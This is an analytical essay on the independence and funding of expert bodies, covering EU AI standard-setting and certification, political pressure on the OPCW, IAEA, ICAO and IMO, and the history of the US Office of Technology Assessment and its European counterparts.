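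Standards bodies should not ban industry experts, since a standard that engineers cannot apply protects nobody. They can still publish the names of the experts' employers, which would not exclude anyone. Industry expertise is also more useful for some questions than for others. An engineer at an AI company may know best how to measure a hiring program's error rate, but has no special authority on how many qualified applicants the program should be allowed to wrongly reject.

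Writing standards by consensus makes companies more likely to comply, because those that helped write a standard know how to meet it and will find it hard to dismiss as unworkable. But consensus also gives industry a way to weaken standards. ISO and the IEC define it as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so a well-staffed industry can keep objecting until a strict requirement becomes vague.

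### The late AI standards

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The delay was understandable, because the EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, which left nine months before the original deadline to write standards that usually take two or three years.

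In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that lets them publish a draft without the final vote if it does well in the public enquiry, and leave the comments for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The measure saves months, but the enquiry is the main chance for people outside the committee to change a text, and their comments cannot affect the first version if the vote is skipped.

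The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so members apparently did vote on this one. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

EN 18286 mainly supports one article of the Act, on how a provider organises its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying "This standard changes everything". The other standards, including those on risk management and data, were still in development in late October 2026. The cybersecurity draft went to public enquiry in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its publication date.

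The EU postponed rules for high-risk AI while it waited for the standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) names the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

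AI companies with employees on JTC 21 gained time because the committee was late. There is no good evidence that any of them stalled on purpose, and the work was hard enough to explain the delay. But legislators had passed a law that was difficult to apply without standards from a private committee, and they had no substitute ready.

### Free access and the income from sales

Until recently, people generally had to pay to read harmonised standards, even though these had legal effects. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit run by the American campaigner Carl Malamud, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four of them, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN and its members, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both, holding that the public's interest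 in access to the law outweighed those commercial interests.

The Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to stop selling them. Catalogues still offer EN 18286 as a paid PDF. In December 2024 ISO and the IEC sued the Commission in the General Court over its release of harmonised standards that contain their material.

The European ruling has had no obvious effect on ISO's or the IEC's income so far. ISO's royalties were flat in 2024 and its own net sales rose by 6%, while the IEC's sales and royalties rose by 7% in 2025. In 2023 an American appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that US law incorporates, and noted that the publishers had little evidence of lost sales after years of free copies online. These figures may understate the risk, because the European ruling covers only standards cited in the Official Journal, and national bodies in Europe,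 which sell most of those, would lose income first.

The IEC puts free standards first on its list of risks. If it lost half its net income from sales and royalties, its yearly operating loss would grow from CHF 3.4 million to about CHF 12 million, which would exhaust its reserves in a little over three years. The IEC would have to raise members' fees by 130% to replace all of that income, and ISO would have to nearly double its fees. Governments could pay instead, but then both organisations would depend on a few public budgets and face late payments, as the IAEA does.

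Outsiders can get the finished text of a cited standard, but the ruling leaves the drafting process closed, so they still cannot find out who argued for which clause. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants. In her final decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to press for more openness.

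### What an AI management certificate means

Companies can now seek an AI certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct failures. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

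ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI requirements to the general standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems, including what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. This should make it harder for a certifier with no knowledge of AI to sell certificates, but it does not change what the certificate covers.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within a stated part of the organisation, not that a model passed a safety test. Two companies that check whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon could both qualify, even if one set a much laxer limit, as long as they documented their reasoning and followed their own procedures. Either could also release a new model between audits and keep its certificate. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an AI evaluation should apply to a particular version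 of a system in a particular use, not to the developer or brand in general.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's article on quality management. The standard and the Act differ on the meaning of risk and on the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company's objectives may include profit and reputation. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, which Smith calls a "home-grown" European standard in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

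EN 18286 has more legal weight than ISO/IEC 42001, but it also covers how a provider works. It applies to high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

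## Control over leaders, staff and findings

Companies influence AI standards through the experts they lend. Governments can similarly influence treaty bodies by appointing the head, sitting on the board, lending staff and deciding who may read the findings. They would keep these powers even if every member paid its dues on time.

### Who sits on the board

The IAEA and ICAO each leave most supervision to a committee of about a fifth of their members.

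| | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Board of Governors, 35 of 180 members | Council, 40 of 193 members |
| How states get seats | The outgoing Board designates 13 and the General Conference elects 22 | The Assembly elects all 40 |
| Length of a seat | One year if designated, two if elected | Three years |
| Head of staff | Director General, four-year term | Secretary General, three-year term |
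| Who appoints the head | The Board, with the General Conference's approval | The Council |

How states get their seats matters most when a powerful state misbehaves. ICAO's Assembly voted Russia off the Council in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists the Council's 40 members, and Russia is not among them. At the IAEA, Russia keeps a designated seat as one of the most advanced nuclear states, although its forces occupy Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, where the agency has stationed staff to monitor safety.

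ICAO's Council had 36 members until 12 June 2026, when an amendment from 2016 entered into force, according to ATC News' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026). In November the Assembly filled the four new seats. Ethiopia and Türkiye won 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). Each of the four governments owns all or part of its national airline. The Chicago Convention bars the people who represent states from having financial interests in airlines, but the ban does not apply to the states themselves.

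The Chicago Convention lets the ICAO Council decide how a Secretary General's appointment can end. The IAEA's Statute has no procedure for removing a Director General early, but this may not protect one from removal. Members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, removed their Director-General even though its founding treaty had no such procedure either.

### The removal of José Bustani

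José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. By early 2002 he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. Bustani later said that the United States wanted him out because inspections would have got in the way of a war. The US government accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale.

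In February 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, and in March it proposed a no-confidence motion against him in the OPCW's Executive Council. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. It failed because such a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

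The United States then called for a special session of the full membership, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The full membership also needs a two-thirds majority, but it does not count abstentions. The 48 states in favor were slightly fewer than half of those that took part, so the motion would have failed again under the Council's rule.

Bustani took the case to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. He told the judges that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. They did not rule on that claim, but they noted that the United States was a major contributor and that the members had acted at its "insistent request". The threat is at least plausible, since late American dues have badly hurt the OPCW in 2026.

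The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision and a Director-General was not a member of staff. The judges rejected both arguments. They called the independence of international officials "an essential guarantee" for the organisations as well as for the officials. They reasoned that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if member states could end appointments whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify removing a head early, but only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the accusations before the states that were about to vote on his dismissal, not before such a body.

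In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries.

The judgment could not undo much. Bustani had not asked for his job back, a successor had been running the organisation for a year, and the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so its members shared the cost, including the seven that had voted to keep him. The United States, which had demanded his removal, faced no separate penalty.

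A legal case note, *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. This is a reasonable objection to treating the case as an employment dispute, because members need some way to replace a head whose political judgement they no longer trust. The ruling still lets them do so by refusing to renew the appointment, but they have to prove misconduct to remove the head sooner.

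### The IAEA in Iraq

The IAEA's head kept his job during the dispute over Iraq, but his findings did not stop the war. Inspectors returned to the country in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution. The IAEA looked for nuclear weapons work, while a separate UN commission, UNMOVIC, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The American and British governments had already said Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, and the United States also said Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

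On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in Iraq and found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He said the documents that supposedly showed Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic, and the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were more likely meant for rockets. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the American government had sent to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

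Having its own evidence from the sites helped the IAEA resist the pressure, because it did not have to rely on what governments told it. It also helped that ElBaradei presented the findings in an open meeting, where nobody could quietly soften them first, and that his term ran until late 2005.

None of this obliged anyone to act on the findings. The findings probably made it easier for other Security Council members to refuse to authorise the war, but the United States and Britain went ahead anyway. An independent body can therefore be correct and still have little influence on a government that has already decided what to do.

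The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, officially because it wanted heads of international organisations to serve no more than two. In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that the US government had intercepted his calls with Iranian diplomats and searched them for material to use against him. Few other governments supported the campaign, and the Board reappointed him in June 2005. Governments that had abstained over Bustani in 2002 may have been less willing to accept US pressure after the Iraq war, when they knew that the inspectors had been right.

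### Borrowed experts

Governments can also influence a body through the staff they lend it. The experts that governments lent to ICAO free of charge in 2025 (its "gratis personnel") were worth 14.9 million Canadian dollars, according to ICAO's *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026). Five countries provided 63% of that.

| Country | Value of staff lent (CAD million) | 2025 dues received (CAD million) |
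|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| China | 2.4 | 17.3 |
| Brazil | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| France | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Brazil and Saudi Arabia each provided staff worth almost as much as their dues. The figures leave out the cash that some governments give ICAO to pay for seconded experts.

Borrowed staff account for about 16% of the value of ICAO's work on air navigation but only 4% in aviation security. ICAO benefits from them because an air traffic specialist from a busy national authority has knowledge that the organisation would struggle to find or afford on the open market.

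The IAEA calls staff lent by governments cost-free experts. Many work in safeguards, where they develop equipment and methods or analyse data. They work under the Director General's authority and have the same duty of confidentiality as regular staff. But those who expect to return to a job at a national nuclear laboratory have a reason to please their employer at home, which will decide on their next promotion. The lending government also chooses whom to offer, and so influences which projects get done first.

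UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for weapons from 1991, relied on experts whom governments lent and paid. In early 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence had used the commission to spy on the Iraqi military for its own purposes. The reports gave some support to Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC that December, it made the inspectors UN employees.

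Doing without borrowed staff can also leave a body short of people. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied heavily on military officers lent free of charge, mostly by rich countries. Developing countries complained that the practice shut out their nationals, and in 1997 the General Assembly restricted it to exceptional cases. The UN sent most of the officers home without replacing them all. In 2000 a UN panel found that the department had only 32 officers to plan and guide the work of 27,000 troops.

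States under inspection also have some control over staff because they can reject individual IAEA inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several of the most experienced inspectors. The agency lost people who knew the Iranian plants well, although Iran broke no rule on recruitment.

### Industry inside state delegations

A government can let a company's employees join its delegation or even speak for it. In 2017 InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, found that 31% of the states at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. A company employee in a delegation can help decide how the state votes. Trade associations also attend IMO meetings, but they do so openly as observers and cannot vote.

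For many years, employees of the American company that runs the Marshall Islands' ship register also represented the country at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In 2015 the country's foreign minister, Tony deBrum, went to the IMO in London and asked for a limit on shipping emissions. The Marshall Islands, whose atolls are barely above sea level, later campaigned for a charge on emissions. The country's position changed because someone at the IMO was now putting its national interest, which had stayed the same, ahead of the register's.

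ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection does much of the organization's work on emissions and noise, and advises the Council. States nominate its members. Airlines, airports and manufacturers each have associations with observer status, while environmental groups share a single coalition. Participants must keep the working papers confidential, so outsiders can read the committee's conclusions but not see who argued for what. Confidentiality has some justification, because manufacturers would be less willing to share engine data if their competitors could read it.

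The committee's 2016 standard for aircraft carbon dioxide emissions suggests that this arrangement can produce weak rules. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group in the environmental coalition, later calculated that the average aircraft delivered in 2016 already met the limits for 2028. Manufacturers may have argued for easy limits, or governments may have wanted to protect the manufacturers, but the confidentiality rules make it hard to find out which.

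Industry does not always want weaker rules. The shipowners' main association was disappointed when the IMO failed to agree on emissions in December 2026, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). Shipowners need to know which fuels to invest in and would rather have one global charge than several regional ones.

### The shipping vote

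The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would require large ships to meet a fuel standard that gets stricter every year. Ships that fall short would pay into a fund run by the IMO to reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) explain in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* that the United States objects mainly to a tax that its own Treasury would neither collect nor spend. In April 2025, American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against supporters, but 63 delegations still backed the draft.

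The United States made more specific threats a week before the final vote that October. Three cabinet members announced that the government might close American ports to ships from supporting countries, restrict visas and impose sanctions on officials, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. American officials went further in private. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine diplomats for The New York Times, including an Asian ambassador who received a warning about his country's sailors. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* reports that European delegates said they had been threatened with personal consequences. The accounts of private threats are anonymous, but there are many of them, and the public statement makes the general approach clear.

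On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Some of the 57 states produce oil and would have opposed the framework anyway, so nobody can say how many votes the threats changed. But changing a few would have been enough to affect the result, since the vote would have been tied if four of the 57 had voted the other way.

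The voting procedure also helped the opponents. Adopting the rules would have taken two-thirds of the votes, but postponing them took only a simple majority. Delegates could see how each state voted, so the United States would have known whom to punish. A secret ballot would have made the threats harder to carry out, but it would also have kept citizens from knowing how their governments voted.

Asked about outside pressure, the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, told reporters that states had the right to express their views and negotiate, and that it was not for him to judge them. The pressure continued in February 2026, when the US State Department was drafting a cable to warn dozens of countries against the fee (Schonhardt, 2026, *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*). *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework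 was still largely intact after talks in September. In November the IMO's Council backed Dominguez for a second four-year term.

In early December 2026, delegates agreed on the outline of a new text instead of holding the postponed vote. They will negotiate the text in April. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline drops the two levels of targets, at least at first, and leaves the new targets blank. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Delegates cannot adopt them before October 2027, according to Naharnet's *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* (2026).

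Dominguez defended the decision not to vote. Gao reports that he argued forcing a vote could have made it harder to agree later on guidelines, verification and certification. His argument is reasonable, since the IMO relies on governments to enforce its rules on their own ships. Still, the United States got most of what it wanted without removing the IMO's head or interfering with its staff, and protecting officials does not help when a government pressures the states that vote.

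### Protections with some record

A fixed term protects a head only until he or she seeks reappointment. In April 2002, three days before Bustani's dismissal, governments voted by 76 to 49 to replace Robert Watson as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. The year before, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced, and the US government supported his rival. Because Watson's term was ending, governments could replace him without accusing him of anything.

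A single long, non-renewable term would prevent this, but a head could still want a different job. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, then the IAEA's Director General, for UN Secretary-General. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for that post, and all five sit on the IAEA's Board. Banning heads from seeking such posts while in office would be simple, though it might put off some good applicants to lead these bodies.

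Rules that allow removal only for serious misconduct work better if a court can step in before the term ends. EU law gives the governors of national central banks this protection. In February 2018 Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a bribery investigation. A year later the EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct, and he went back to work. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, and he appealed. The rule can thus keep someone facing serious charges in office, but unlike Bustani, Rimšēvičs got a ruling while he could still return to his job.

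The best-tested way to keep governments from influencing a body through the staff they lend is for the body to employ its own experts, recruited from many countries, as UNMOVIC did. A body that can't afford this can borrow staff from several governments, so that none supplies most of the people working on one question. It can also keep borrowed staff from working on findings about the country that lent them.

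Publishing methods and disagreements protects findings from later attack. In March 2019 the OPCW reported that chlorine had probably been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma the year before. Two months later an internal assessment leaked, in which one of its inspectors argued that the gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Russia, Syria's ally, used the leak to attack the whole investigation. In 2023 another OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and explained in detail why it had rejected other explanations. The inspector was therefore probably wrong, but the OPCW would have found its findings much easier to defend if it had published his argument and its reply in 2019.

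## National offices that advise parliaments on technology

Parliaments also need findings they can trust, but they usually want to know what a technology will do, not whether someone has broken a rule. Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects and what legislators could do about them. An office that does this work does not certify anything and cannot punish anyone, so it has influence only if politicians who disagree with one another believe its reports. The best-known example, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), earned a good deal of trust from both parties but still lost its funding.

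### How OTA worked

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress had to judge missile defences and supersonic aircraft largely on evidence from the executive agencies that proposed them. *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) traces the creation of the Office of Technology Assessment to Congress's growing mistrust of Presidents Johnson and Nixon. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required the new office, which opened in 1974, to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

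The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 put the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The chair alternated between the two chambers every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner.

A study by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. OTA also wanted the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and its board had to approve the project. A small team then gathered evidence with help from an advisory panel of people with opposing interests. For a 1993 study of the costs and profits of drug research, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. The final report set out several policy options without recommending any. Some legislators found this frustrating,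 but it let both parties use the same report.

Some reports clearly affected the law. In 1983 a committee asked OTA to examine lie detectors. OTA reviewed the existing research and found no scientific support for using them to screen staff. Five years later Congress strictly limited employers' use of the tests.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. From 1985 Congress capped OTA's staff at 143, so the office also relied on contractors. In its mature years it published 20 to 30 reports annually, each costing about half a million dollars. Keiper reports that Congress used OTA's options for one government computer project and saved several hundred million dollars, more than OTA cost in ten years.

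### Independence from its own board

In the early years of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), board members placed their own aides on its staff. The practice caused a crisis in 1977, when the first director, Emilio Daddario, suddenly resigned. A Republican board member also quit, complaining that the chair, Senator Edward Kennedy, had turned the board into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take over OTA and Daddario denied being forced out, but the suspicion was still damaging.

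The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on the right to hire and fire staff. By his own account, a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget if Peterson ended the patronage. Peterson replied that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization". He won that right, which gave OTA an independent staff.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) estimates that the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) needed most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one closer to the centre-left, reported that members of both parties considered OTA "highly credible", according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

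### The missile-defence papers

OTA's most serious dispute concerned President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract, who concluded that the chance of a workable shield was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The director, John Gibbons, sent it to three reviewers, and after they praised it he refused to withdraw it.

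The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the reviewers had been unsympathetic to missile defence from the start. It accused one OTA division of trying to discredit the plan but praised OTA's quality controls in general.

Carter was probably right about the technology, since no administration built the shield Reagan had described. But OTA had published the paper without its usual advisory panel, so critics could dismiss it as one man's opinion. Two fuller studies, in 1985 and 1988, were also pessimistic. Democrats used the 1988 report to argue for cutting the programme, and many Republicans remained resentful.

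### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about 1% of Congress's budget, so closing it saved little. Keiper argues that the closure's value was symbolic because eliminating a whole agency made the promise look serious.

The official reason for closing OTA was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, said that OTA "has done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. *The OTA Legacy*, which OTA produced itself, describes its analysis as deeper and more technical than that of the other agencies. OTA was defending itself, but Keiper, who takes conservative complaints about it seriously, also found little overlap.

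Critics had a better case when they said OTA was too slow. Its reports typically took 18 to 24 months, and Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that many arrived after Congress had decided. Former staff answered that OTA mostly studied slow problems that would come before Congress repeatedly. This was true of nuclear proliferation and population ageing, but it didn't help committees that had to vote within a month.

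Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased, though few said so publicly. Resentment over its 1984 and 1985 papers on missile defence probably reduced its support, but does not explain why it lost its funding when it did. Republicans controlled the Senate when the papers appeared, and OTA kept its funding. The slowness of its reports does not explain the timing either, because they had been slow for years.

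By 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had few defenders in Congress. Many members were new, and most of the newcomers hardly knew OTA existed because it had worked mainly for committee chairs. A former insider interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* calls this narrow base of support one of OTA's key vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists goes further and says OTA closed for lack of demand. Lack of demand explains why so few members resisted the closure, but not why anyone wanted it.

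The US House of Representatives voted to move the functions of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to the Congressional Research Service, according to the Senate committee's report on the bill. The proposal would have kept about $15 million of OTA's $22 million budget. The senators objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the proposal failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

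### Did a divided Congress make OTA neutral?

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, which the political scientist Bruce Bimber published a year after the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, disputed the common view that politics inevitably makes experts partisan. A president's adviser gains by supporting the policies of a single employer. OTA worked for many committees and two parties, any of which might control its budget after the next election. Neutrality was its safest strategy because helping one side would have made an enemy of the other.

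The 1977 crisis fits this argument. OTA's reputation was worst when one senator seemed to dominate it, and improved once its staff no longer owed their jobs to individual board members. Its habit of offering options also makes sense for an office that could not risk offending either party.

OTA's closure is harder to reconcile with Bimber's argument. It doesn't refute the argument, which is about how experts behave, but neutrality was evidently not enough to keep OTA open. Neutrality gave both parties a reason to tolerate OTA but gave neither a strong reason to fight for it. Cato Unbound makes a similar point, and quotes Bimber's own observation that OTA's role was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, has to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve, whereas no bill needed an OTA report.

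Although both parties had the same number of seats on OTA's board, they did not have equal use of the office. Democrats had controlled the House for forty years, so every House committee chair who asked for a study was a Democrat. Republicans could block requests or add their own through the chair, but a newly elected Republican could reasonably see OTA as part of the old majority's staff.

### The auditor's science team

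Part of OTA's work eventually went to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO carried out a trial assessment of biometric border controls in 2002 and set up a dedicated science team in 2019, with plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Besides assessing technology, the team oversees research programmes and helps auditors analyse data, according to GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*.

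*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has published or begun since 2019, about six a year. Eight have AI in their titles and cover subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and cybersecurity. GAO's team also writes two-page summaries for legislators who will not read a full report.

Being part of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives the technology assessment team much broader support in Congress than the Office of Technology Assessment had. GAO regularly works for the leaders of more than 90% of standing committees, and laws require about half of its current work. It also estimates that its work saved $62.7 billion in fiscal 2025.

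But because the science team is part of GAO, political opposition to GAO also threatens the team. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House denies that GAO has any authority over the executive branch. In 2025 the House considered cutting GAO's budget by nearly half. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that this would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, 63% of the workforce, and reverse the growth in scientific expertise, according to MeriTalk. The cut did not become law, and GAO received $811.9 million for 2026, the same as the year before.

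In May 2026 a House committee approved another cut to GAO's budget, this time of 25%. A Senate draft in November would instead provide $860 million, according to Heller (2026), *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. Even with that increase, GAO could fund 143 fewer full-time posts than in 2026, because costs have risen while its budget has stayed flat. GAO has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025.

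No statute specifically authorises the science team, so GAO could shrink or reorganise it without a vote. A July fact sheet, *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), proposes making the team permanent, but the bill still needed legislators to sponsor it. FAI's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* suggests a separate budget line and guaranteed research independence. A separate line would protect the team's money from GAO's other needs, but it would also make the team an easier target for cuts, as OTA was.

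### Attempts to revive OTA

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). Adjusted for inflation, $6 million is less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget.

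A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and the bill specifies no funding. Scientists and engineers could join for up to a year while on leave from universities, research groups or companies.

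The two-week limit addresses the old complaint about speed, but two weeks is too short to assemble a panel of opponents, hear them out and have a draft reviewed, so the office would also need to do slower studies. Borrowed staff would create the same problem that the IAEA and ICAO have with experts on loan. An engineer on leave from an AI company could advise Congress on a law that the company opposes, and then go back to work there.

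### The European offices

European parliaments have kept their technology offices alive on much smaller budgets than OTA's.

| Office | Main source of money | Who chooses the topics | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | Congress | Mostly committee chairs, with the board's approval | Staff and contractors |
| GAO's science team | Congress, within GAO's budget | Mostly Congress, by law or request | GAO staff |
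| POST, United Kingdom | Both Houses of Parliament | The office, advised by its board | Staff and visiting researchers |
| TAB, Germany | The Bundestag | A parliamentary committee | An outside institute |
| STOA, European Parliament | The European Parliament | A panel of members | Mostly outside contractors |
| Danish Board of Technology, until 2012 | The Danish state | Its own board | Staff, often with panels of citizens |

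The British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 as a charity funded by donations, and Parliament took over its funding a few years later. According to the encyclopedia entry *Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, its board has six members of the Commons, four of the Lords, four outsiders from science and some senior parliamentary staff. The members of the Commons roughly reflect the balance of parties, so the governing party usually has the most. OTA's equal split between parties would be hard to copy in a parliament with several parties.

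POST mainly writes short briefings, which it bases on "extensive consultation with experts and stakeholders". Doctoral students write many of them during placements paid for by research funders and universities. In early 2025 its publications included two briefings on AI in mental healthcare, one on opportunities and one on ethics and regulation, according to w4mp's *Are you making the most of POST* (2025). In 2026 POST was also publishing "rapid response" articles. It avoids OTA's problem with deadlines by attempting less, so a legislator who wants a full analysis of a difficult question needs another source.

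Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, contracts out its technology assessment to a research institute in Karlsruhe, which has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) since 1990. The contracts usually last five years and have recently been worth roughly €2 million a year. The parliamentary committee for research decides what TAB studies, normally after the party groups have agreed, and receives the final reports. TAB published a paper on ChatGPT and similar language models in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release.

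The contract gives TAB's researchers some distance from politics, because the institute employs them and has other income. A party leader cannot place an aide on the staff. But the Bundestag can let a contract expire more quietly than it could abolish an agency, so the institute has a reason to keep every large party content. Bimber would expect this to make TAB neutral, and its record is consistent with that. Studies of some awkward topics may also be harder to start, since the parties have to agree on the topics.

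The European Parliament has a panel, STOA, made up of members from several committees. The panel chooses the topics and commissions most studies from universities and consultants, and a small secretariat in the Parliament's research service manages them. In 2020 STOA published a study by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor of how EU data protection law applies to AI. Hiring a different team for each study gives STOA access to specialists that no small office could employ. But STOA loses much of their knowledge when they finish, and the quality of a study depends heavily on who wins the contract.

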